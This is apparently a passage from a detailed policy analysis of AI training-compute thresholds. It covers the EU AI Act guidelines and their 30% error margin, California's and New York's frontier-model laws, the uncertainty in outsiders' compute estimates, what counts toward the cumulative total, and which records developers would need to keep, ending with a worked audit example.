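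If the company can't estimate the original figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Someone who used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would become a provider if the original figure couldn't be estimated, but not if it was known. The Commission expects few modifications to be this large at present.

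### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the number remains in state law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved that September, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release one and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and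 New York's governor signed a closely matching version of the RAISE Act on 27 March.

As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier Senate text had a second condition, that the compute used in training cost more than $100 million, calculated from average published prices for cloud computing in the United States when training began. The amended Act has no cost condition, and neither version contains a rule for counting operations.

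Neither state's legislature set a margin of error or a method of measurement. Neither made the threshold a rebuttable presumption, so a model above 10^26 operations meets the compute part of the definition, however weak it is. The reports that developers must publish cover details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A developer could therefore decide that its model falls below the threshold without declaring a figure.

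Both states have ways to fill the gap. New York's new oversight office can adopt regulations to implement the Act, and these might include a counting method. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, the department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether anyone else can verify that. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

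Congress could override the state laws before either review produces a method. In June, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described a House proposal to suspend state AI rules for three years. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) covered another House bill, H.R. 9925, which would create a federal system of oversight for frontier AI. By September, senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). All three were still proposals when these reports appeared.

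### What the 30% is measured against

The Commission lets providers use any method if, in their "best judgement", the result is "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, not the true value, so if a provider reports 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value should be between 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25.

An estimate may therefore be too high by a factor of up to 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7) or too low by a factor of up to 1.3. Two honest providers with identical training runs could report figures that differ by a factor of up to 1.86.

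The choice of basis can decide whether a given mistake is acceptable:

| Error | Reported ÷ true | Error as share of reported figure | Error as share of true figure | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the shortcut for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.94 | 7% | 6% | yes |
| Including a repeated forward pass that shouldn't count | 1.33 | 25% | 33% | yes |
| Assuming 50% utilisation when it was 30% | 1.67 | 40% | 67% | no |
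| Counting each multiply-add as one operation | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | no |
| The 2017 Transformer paper's own figure | 3.3 | 70% | 229% | no |

The second row covers a common way to save memory, in which developers discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. The guidelines exclude this repeated work. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass and wrongly counts it, the total rises from three units of work to four. The extra unit is 25% of the estimate, which is within the 30% the Commission allows. It is about 33% of the true value, so the error would be too large if the limit were measured against that instead.

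Estimates within the margin of the threshold are treated like any others. A provider that estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify the Commission, even though the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, so some models may be misclassified.

The Commission allows a margin of error because precise estimates can be difficult, particularly before training is complete. Outsiders' estimates would rarely fall within that margin, since their two methods differ by more than 30% on average even for well-documented models. A provider has better information because it can count the tokens it processed and measure its own utilisation.

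The 30% margin also has a weak legal basis because the Act itself doesn't include it. The margin comes from the Commission's guidelines, which describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act but don't bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### The two methods in the guidelines

The annex to the guidelines describes the same two methods that researchers use for historical systems. A provider can use different methods for different stages of training. For large language models of the standard design, the European Commission accepts 6 × parameters × tokens as a shortcut.

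One of the Commission's examples shows how much the hardware method depends on utilisation. An image generator is trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on processors with a peak of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at about 10^23 FLOP (1.08 × 10^23 before rounding). At 30%, the lower end of Epoch AI's typical range, the result would be 6.5 × 10^22. Any utilisation below about 46% puts the model under the general-purpose threshold, so a provider would need to measure utilisation instead of assuming it.

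The annex also contains what looks like a mistake about when the shortcut is safe. The shortcut ignores the attention products, which the Commission treats as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Every current language model passes that test, since a model with a billion parameters would pass it even with an input of a billion tokens. The comparison should probably be with the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the network. In a standard design, the attention products add roughly this fraction to the other operations:

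number of input tokens ÷ (12 × width)

For a width of 8,192, they add about 8% with inputs of 8,192 tokens and 133% with inputs of 131,072 tokens. In the second case, the shortcut would give less than half the true total. Developers often use inputs this long only near the end of training, which limits the error, but a provider that relied on the test as written would have no warning of the error.

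Article 3(67) of the Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. A multiply-add therefore contains at least two operations, and the Commission's shortcut counts it as two. The California and New York laws don't define an operation, so a developer there could argue that a multiply-add is only one, which would allow twice as many multiply-adds before reaching the threshold.

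The Commission wants all operations counted equally whatever their numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. But the Act refers to floating-point operations, and the state laws also include integer ones. AlphaZero generated its games mostly with 8-bit integer arithmetic, which California's wording covers but a literal reading of the Act would leave out.

### What cumulative training compute includes

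The guidelines use "training compute" for two different quantities. For the 10^23 threshold, it means the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. For the 10^25 threshold, it means the cumulative total, which covers all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The state laws list fewer activities:

| Activity | EU cumulative total | California and New York |
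|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | included | included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | included | included |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | included, even for samples the developer discards | not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | excluded | not mentioned |
| Training the parent model in distillation | excluded | not mentioned |
| Training models whose weights are merged into the final one | included | not mentioned |
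| Training separate reward models | excluded | not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | excluded | not mentioned |

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and developers adjust its weights to make the better answers more likely. Synthetic data are training examples that a model has generated. Distillation means training one model to imitate another, called the parent.

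These rules can move a model across the threshold even if the accuracy of its developer's measurements stays the same. Suppose a developer pretrains a 300-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens. Of these, 0.5 trillion are synthetic, selected from 5 trillion that another model of the same size generated. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with about 6 for training on it.

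| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating 200 billion tokens | 2 × 3 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning: training on them | 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^11 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Synthetic data the developer used | 2 × 3 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^11 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
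| Synthetic data the developer discarded | 2 × 3 × 10^11 × 4.5 × 10^12 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.07 × 10^25 |

The total is just above 10^25 only because it includes the discarded samples. The Commission counts them because the developer could not have selected the best tenth without generating the rest. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, none of the compute used to generate them would count, and the total would fall to 7.7 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public data because a developer may be unable to distinguish them from other material on the internet. But the exclusion may let a developer lower its total by publishing data it generated itself.

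Distillation can make a model's compute total misleadingly small. If a parent model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, none of that counts towards the total for a smaller model trained to imitate it. The parent's forward passes presumably do count if its outputs stay private, since those outputs are a form of synthetic data. New York's original Act had a separate provision for distilled models, but the amended version dropped it.

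The guidelines do not specify whether the computation used to train a base model counts once or several times when fine-tuned versions of it are merged. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two fine-tuned versions with 5 × 10^23 each and averages their weights. The computation used for both versions counts. If the shared base counts once, the total is 7 × 10^24. If it counts once for each version, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 and the model crosses the threshold. Counting it once is more sensible because the computer performed those operations only once.

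The Commission's rule excludes discarded runs that helped only by teaching people something, much like the final-run convention in historical datasets. But it refers specifically to "lessons learnt by humans", so an automated search like Google's Neural Architecture Search might count today, while trials by hand would not. It is unclear how the rule applies when AI agents design the experiments and people only review the results.

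### The disagreement over synthetic data

Recital 111 of the Act includes synthetic data by naming "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" as activities that count. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues instead recommend counting all computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", with specific exclusions allowed. Read literally, their test would leave out synthetic data generation, because generating a training example changes no weights.

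They don't read it quite so literally for AlphaGo Zero. They count its self-play because the games were much less useful for training any other network. By the same reasoning, a model's attempts during reinforcement learning should count, but text that a finished model wrote and that any developer could reuse probably should not. Recital 111 doesn't make this distinction.

The Commission follows the recital for the 10^25 threshold and adopts the study's position, in almost the same words, for the 10^23 threshold. The model in the example above therefore has a training compute of about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the 10^23 threshold and 1.07 × 10^25 for the 10^25 threshold. The recital's approach is harder to avoid by moving work from training into data generation, but it requires providers to track every sample they generate and discard.

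There is also no standard method for adding up compute across the stages. Erben and colleagues, who relied partly on informal discussions with employees of AI companies, say one is needed. They add that developers now update models so often that it can be hard to tell a new model from a modified one. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as part of the same model, so each update adds to the total, and a model released below 10^25 FLOP can cross the threshold later.

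### The distance from early systems

AlexNet's estimated training compute is more than seven orders of magnitude below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, so no plausible error in an early figure changes a legal result. Even if AlexNet's figure were a thousand times too low, about the size of the gap between the two perceptron entries, the corrected figure would still be some 200 times below the 10^23 indicator and 20,000 times below the systemic-risk threshold.

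OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero (2017), about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, is above the general-purpose indicator, while Epoch AI's estimate, 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, is far below it. The discrepancy has no legal effect, because a program that only plays Go generates neither language nor images. The Commission's examples of models outside the definition include one trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or video games.

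## What a several-fold error does near a threshold

Suppose an outsider estimates that a language model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is twice that, 10^25 FLOP, so the model appears to be exempt from the strictest rules. That conclusion is wrong if the true figure is more than double the estimate, and the chance of this depends on how wide the error range is.

Epoch AI's confidence labels supply three 90% ranges to try: factors of 3, 10 and 31. The calculation assumes that errors are log-normal, which means that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. For a factor of 3, the steps are:

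1. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so one standard deviation is 0.477 ÷ 1.645 = 0.290 orders of magnitude.
2. The threshold is twice the estimate, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.301.
3. The threshold is therefore 0.301 ÷ 0.290 = 1.04 standard deviations above the estimate.
4. About 15% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

| 90% range | One standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Distance to the threshold (standard deviations) | Chance that the true value is above 10^25 |
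|---|---|---|---|
| factor of 3 | 0.29 | 1.04 | 15% |
| factor of 10 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 31% |
| factor of 31 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 37% |

A wider range raises the chance, but never above 50%, because the calculation treats the true value as equally likely to be above or below the estimate. The same percentages apply to the chance that a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP is really below the threshold.

The calculation also assumes that the estimator does not tend to err high or low. If such estimates are usually 1.5 times too high, the best guess for this model is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and with a factor-of-3 range the chance falls from 15% to 5%. If they are usually 1.5 times too low, the chance rises to 33%. Very large errors are also rare under a bell curve, but a mistake such as multiplying by the number of epochs twice can put an estimate off by a factor of 20 or more.

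### Why the scarcity of large models lowers the chances

The percentages in the table are based only on the estimate and don't account for how rare very large models are. An estimate of 5 × 10^24 could come from a larger model that someone underestimated or a smaller one that someone overestimated. The second explanation is more likely because there are more small models than large ones.

Model counts from spring 2025 allow a rough correction. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data and reports about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP. The count therefore fell by a factor of about 3.3 for each tenfold increase in compute.

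If that rate of decline holds at every size, the chance that the example model is above the threshold drops to about 8% for a factor of 3, 11% for a factor of 10 and 8% for a factor of 31. The widest range no longer gives the highest chance, because an estimate that uncertain provides little information about the model. The chance then depends mostly on how common models of each size are, and most models are small.

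The correction's accuracy depends on the comparison group. If the model is a leading company's flagship, the relevant group is other flagships, most of which are large, and the correction could shrink or even reverse.

### Doubtful figures and months of growth

With the 30% margin in the EU guidelines, a model's classification is in doubt only if its declared compute is between 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP (10^25 ÷ 1.3) and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP (10^25 ÷ 0.7).

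The doubtful zone is much wider for outsiders' estimates. Another way to judge its width is to convert each error into the time that the largest training runs take to grow by the same factor:

time in years = log(error factor) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| Error | Figures in doubt around 10^25 (FLOP) | Equivalent growth at 4 to 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the reported figure | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 | 2 to 3 months |
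| factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | 8 to 10 months |
| factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 17 to 20 months |
| factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | 26 to 30 months |

If a developer's training compute grows at the usual rate, a threefold underestimate makes its models appear to cross a threshold about nine months later than they do. Several models might come out in that time.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported a factor of 4.3 a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010.

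Compute growth among the largest models may have slowed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimate in the database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is less than twice the figure for Grok 4, released in July 2025. If the record kept rising at that pace, about 1.7 times a year, a factor of three would equal two years of growth instead of nine months. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the database may lack an estimate for a larger model.

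Chip supply is another reason to expect slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 5 a year, its share of those chips must double every year, unless it also runs for longer or uses them more efficiently.

Longer training runs have contributed to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but it expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic, a limit that developers may reach around 2027. If training time stopped growing, compute growth of 5 times a year would fall to about 3.6, and compute would take ten months to triple. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

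### Estimating a model whose developer discloses nothing

About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and according to Our World in Data, many of these are among the newest leading models. About the same share of systems from before 2013 lack a figure, but today's companies generally know their training compute and keep it secret from competitors.

For 2023, Epoch AI had a training-compute figure for 44 of 70 notable models, not counting variants built on an existing model. Many of the figures in its database are outsiders' estimates, so the share of developers that disclose their compute must be lower.

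When a developer publishes the details of a model's training, little doubt remains about how much compute it used. The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, differ by about two weeks of growth in training compute, and both are well above the EU threshold and well below California's.

Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but that estimate relies on second-hand reports. Epoch AI labels it "speculative", which, taken literally, means a 90% range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Based on that range alone, there is about a 36% chance that the true value was below the threshold.

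When even second-hand reports are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known, such as the Llama 3 family. The curves are S-shaped because scores start near the level of guessing and flatten out near 100%. Epoch AI then reads off the compute at which each curve matches the model's score. It checks the curves by leaving out some of the results and predicting them, and combines the estimate with anything else it knows about the developer's resources.

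The method becomes less accurate when scores approach a benchmark's maximum. On an S-shaped curve where ten times as much compute raises the score from 50% to 88%, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to about 10% more compute, while a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to about 84% more. Using many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this problem.

A more serious weakness is that the curves assume a developer of typical efficiency. If a company's methods reach the same score with a third of the usual compute, the estimate will be three times too high on every benchmark, and averaging over benchmarks won't help. Epoch AI partly guards against this by fitting the curves to similarly efficient models. For leading language models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as Llama 3 or more so. But outsiders can't easily tell how efficient a secretive developer is.

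### The Claude estimates of 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, the limit covers post-training as well as pretraining.

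Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on the same forum, responded by revising a guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The inputs in that reply reproduce both totals with the usual shortcut:

| Input | First guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
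| Training compute (6 × active parameters × tokens) | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nesov had inferred the number of parameters from what it seemed to cost Anthropic to run the models for customers, assuming that the chips ran at 60–70% of their capacity. At around 40%, the same cost implies a smaller model. Nesov also assumed that a smaller model trains on proportionally fewer tokens, so the number of parameters affects the compute estimate twice. Together with the lower ratio of tokens to parameters, this makes the new estimate about a quarter of the old one.

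A fourfold error equals about a year of growth in training compute. In this case the error also determines whether the model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 operations, since the first guess is above it and the second is below. Both are above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the correction makes no difference there.

The revised figure is still a guess, and Nesov chose the new inputs partly to fit Anthropic's statement. That statement gives only an upper limit for "most" models, so we can't tell from it how large the usual overestimate was. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses 3 × 10^26 for one of them, Fable 5.0. Estimates for other companies aren't necessarily too high either. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026),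 a Chinese news report on comments by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish.

It was not the first such correction. Willison reports that Anthropic, in a 2025 message about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also said that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars and that future models would be much bigger.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's law, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026 because capable models can fall below the higher threshold. The company expects the change to bring more of its own models under regulation.

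Lowering the threshold would also make some classifications more certain. With a factor-of-3 range, a model estimated at 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP has about a 32% chance of being above 10^26, but only about a 0.1% chance of being below 10^25. The uncertainty would shift to smaller models, whose developers may have fewer resources for measuring compute.

### What a shared bias does to the number of covered models

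Regulators also use estimates to judge how many models a threshold covers. If every estimate is three times too high, the models counted as above 10^25 FLOP are actually those above 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the rate the number of models fell with higher thresholds in spring 2025, that count would be about 76% too high.

The effect is larger where the number of models falls faster as compute increases. Kumar and Manning cite estimates of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP but only 2 above 10^26, a fifteenfold drop. At that rate, the same threefold bias would make the count about 3.6 times too high, although a rate based on two models is very uncertain.

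Random errors also inflate counts. More models lie just below the threshold than just above it, so errors push more models up across it than down. With the slower rate of decline, random errors with a 90% range of a factor of 3 raise the count by about 6%. A range of a factor of 10 raises it by about 30%, and a factor of 31 by about 79%.

Missing estimates have the opposite effect, because a count can include only models that have an estimate. About half of the notable models lack one, so the count could be too low even if most of the estimates are too high.

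Biased estimates can also mislead lawmakers when they choose the threshold. Suppose they want to cover a group of models that outsiders estimate used 3 × 10^26 FLOP each, and they set the threshold at 10^26 to leave some room. If the true figures are a quarter of the estimates, each model used only 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the law covers none of them.

### Forecasts of the number of covered models

Kumar and Manning project the total compute the world will devote to AI, assign part of it to training, and divide that part among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI starts with spending on the largest training run, then estimates the smaller runs. It counts only notable models and treats versions built on the same pretraining run as one model.

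| Forecast | Models above | By | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | end of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | end of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high values are the ends of a 90% range, while Epoch AI's come from separate scenarios. The projections in Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre are much further apart, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models.

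Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about growth. In Epoch AI's low scenario for 2030, the largest cluster of chips costs $30 billion and three models a year come close to the largest training run. In its high scenario, the cluster costs about $1 trillion and more than 50 models a year come close. The resulting counts differ almost ninefold.

A threefold bias in the compute estimates would have a smaller effect, equivalent to delaying the forecast by about nine months. Epoch AI's middle count roughly doubles each year, so the 2030 figure would fall from 235 to about 140, still well inside the range of its scenarios.

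Errors in the assumed growth rate also compound. Kumar and Manning assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1 times a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After four years, growth of 4.6 times a year would give 2.7 times as much compute as growth of 3.6 times a year. If the bias in today's figures stays constant, it changes the projection for every year by the same factor.

The two forecasts can't confirm each other, because both use Epoch AI's data on notable models. Kumar and Manning expect their middle values to be too low, particularly for models far below the frontier, since the data leave out many smaller models. They also warn that their count is not the number of models a law would cover, partly because some models will be available only in other countries and some won't be general-purpose.

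A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would be less exposed to both problems. Kumar and Manning forecast that a stable 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within one order of magnitude of that run, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A bias that multiplies every estimate by the same factor would cancel out, because the threshold would shift by that factor too. However, an error in the estimate for the largest run alone would move the threshold for every model.

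### How much precision is worth having

Measuring compute more accurately helps only if compute is a reasonable guide to which models need attention. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail.

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind have made a similar case with examples such as OpenAI's o1, which was probably made by giving GPT-4o extra training in step-by-step reasoning and also takes longer to answer. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. The writers guess that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. That increase is well within the EU's 30% margin, so two declared figures might not show which model had used more compute.

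Distillation can change the relationship between training compute and capability by a much larger factor. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute, a reduction of about 33 times. Web search and coding tools can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Even an exact figure for a model's own training compute would not account for gains from distillation or tools.

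The answer also depends on what each figure includes. In the same article, Epoch AI says its estimates leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU's cumulative total includes when the data stay private. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating its synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. A gap of that size would use up most of the legal margin even without any measurement error.

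In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter. Developers can measure it before they release a model, and regulators can use it to choose which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler advise against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The critics from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind largely agree with using it as a first filter, and add that developers allocate compute before training and others can audit it afterwards.

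A compute threshold can tolerate some errors if a later step corrects them. The EU's rebuttable presumption provides such a step. California and New York have none, so an error near 10^26 FLOP has a more direct effect there. In either system, an error that wrongly places a model below the threshold is harder to detect, because the model may never be examined more closely.

By a rough calculation from the spring 2025 counts, a factor-of-3 error would leave the classification of about 36 models near 10^25 FLOP in doubt, compared with about 9 for a 30% error and about 5 for a 15% error. This assumes that the number of models falls by the same factor of 3.3 throughout the range. Replacing outsiders' estimates with developers' own measurements would therefore resolve far more doubtful cases than making those measurements twice as precise.

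## Records a developer would have to keep

A developer can measure its own training compute far better than an outsider can, but only if it records the right facts during training. The table lists facts that matter because not knowing them distorted or prevented the historical estimates discussed earlier. A developer today could document each one with a short record.

| Unknown | Estimate it affected | Record that would settle it |
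|---|---|---|
| Examples processed | Kohonen's 1981 network, which has no figure, perhaps for this reason | running count of examples or tokens, repeats included |
| Epochs | zip-code network of 1989, probably 23 times too high | size of each dataset and number of passes through it |
| Active connections | perceptron, with two figures a thousandfold apart | design file, with the parameters active for each token and the input length |
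| Machine | Google's 2016 translation system, half the figure if its 96 processors were single GPUs | type and number of processors in each run |
| Duration | production version of the same system, scaled up by a guessed factor of about 32 | start and stop times, with interruptions |
| Utilisation | 2017 Transformer, about three times too high | readings from the processors' own counters |
| Number format | MedBERT, uncertain by up to a factor of four | format of the main calculations in each stage |
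| Boundary of the run | AlphaGo Zero, with two figures about 200-fold apart | register of runs, with each run's purpose and starting point |

Some of these records overlap, which helps catch mistakes. Someone who could see both the size of the zip-code network's training set and the running count would be unlikely to multiply by the number of passes twice.

Most of the facts are already in configuration files and in the software that assigns jobs to processors. Developers have to measure utilisation separately, and outsiders rarely see the result. When Epoch AI studied what drives the growth in training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. The measurement has to come from the hardware to be an independent check on the operation count.

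### What the European rules cover

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation for general-purpose models, including the architecture, number of parameters, number of data points, computational resources used for training, training time and energy consumption. It doesn't name the processor type, utilisation or number format, although "other relevant details related to the training" could cover all three.

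A more specific list is in the model documentation form, part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). Companies that sign this voluntary code commit to documenting at least what the form contains. For the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, it has fields for:

- training compute to two significant digits, with the method of measurement
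- training time in calendar days and in processor-days for each type of chip
- the total number of parameters and the number of data points
- the names of any general-purpose models that the new one modifies.

The form has no fields for utilisation, number format, active parameters or the compute used in each stage. The number of epochs appears only in a sample answer to a question about the training process. "Number of data points" means the size of the dataset, so if a developer trained on its data four times, a correct entry would be only a quarter of the number of tokens processed.

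An authority could still work out the number of active parameters from another field, which gives the computation needed for a stated task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model that needs 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP for that task has about 70 billion active parameters (1.4 × 10^16 ÷ 200,000), whatever its total size.

Rounding errors are easier to avoid. The form accepts processor-days to one significant digit, so an entry of 1 × 10^5 could stand for anything from 95,000 to 150,000. At the upper end, rounding alone causes a larger error than the 30% the Commission allows for the whole estimate.

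In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) also expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A careful provider would include utilisation and number format in that documentation. But without a fixed list of what to record, two providers may record different facts.

The documentation duties don't apply to most models released under free and open-source licences unless they pose systemic risk. A provider that wrongly estimates that its open model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may therefore believe it doesn't have to keep the records that would reveal the mistake.

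### The Joint Research Centre study and the industry guidance

Erben and colleagues list five records for regulators to check: the hardware allocated to each stage, utilisation, the estimation method and its assumptions, the training duration, and the architecture, including which parameters are active. The list covers utilisation and active parameters better than the official form does, but it omits the number of tokens and the number format, both inputs to their own formulas. They mention both elsewhere in the study, so the omission is probably an oversight.

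| Record | Annex XI | Documentation form | Erben and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples or tokens | size of dataset | size of dataset | not listed |
| Epochs | not listed | in a sample answer only | not listed |
| Active parameters | total only | total only | listed |
| Processors | not listed | processor-days by type | listed for each stage |
| Duration | listed | listed | listed |
| Utilisation | not listed | not listed | listed |
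| Number format | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Boundary of the run | not listed | names of base models | stages only |
| Energy | listed | listed | not listed |

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, covers what compute to count but does not list the records to keep. It excludes discarded branches and repeated forward passes from the count, and accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. It counts separately trained models as one only if further training then joined them, so a chatbot and a separate safety filter would remain two models.

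The brief describes the hardware method as multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak speed, without mentioning utilisation. A developer that followed this literally for a run at 40% utilisation would get a figure 2.5 times too high, much like the figure in the 2017 Transformer paper.

A developer also needs to record the compute it leaves out of the total. A developer that excludes a discarded branch has to be able to show that the branch existed, how much compute it used and that none of its weights reached the final model.

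### A worked audit

Suppose a developer declares that it used 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a mixture-of-experts model with 700 billion parameters, 70 billion of them active for each token. It trained the model on NVIDIA H100 processors, each with a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. The example is invented, but its numbers are realistic for a model of this size.

The run register lists the processor-hours and tokens for each stage, and utilisation comes from the processors' counters. The auditor applies the usual two formulas, counting 6 FLOP per active parameter for each training token and 2 for each generated token.

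| Stage | Processor-hours | Utilisation | Hardware estimate (FLOP) | Tokens | Operation count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8,000,000 | 40% | 1.14 × 10^25 | 20 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 22,000 | 35% | 2.7 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 320,000 | 10% | 1.1 × 10^23 | 800 billion | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning: training on them | 360,000 | 35% | 4.5 × 10^23 | 800 billion | 3.4 × 10^23 |
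| Total | 8,702,000 | | 1.20 × 10^25 | | 8.9 × 10^24 |

The hardware estimate is 1.35 times the operation count. It is above the EU threshold and the operation count is below it, so the auditor has to find out why the two differ.

The training configuration explains most of the difference between the hardware estimate and the operation count. To save memory, the developer repeated each forward pass. The counters included this repeated work, which the Commission excludes, so the auditor subtracts it. It makes up a quarter of the hardware estimate for the three stages that trained the model. The estimate for generating answers stays the same, because generation has no backward pass and so didn't require repeated forward passes. The total hardware estimate falls to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, within 2% of the operation count.

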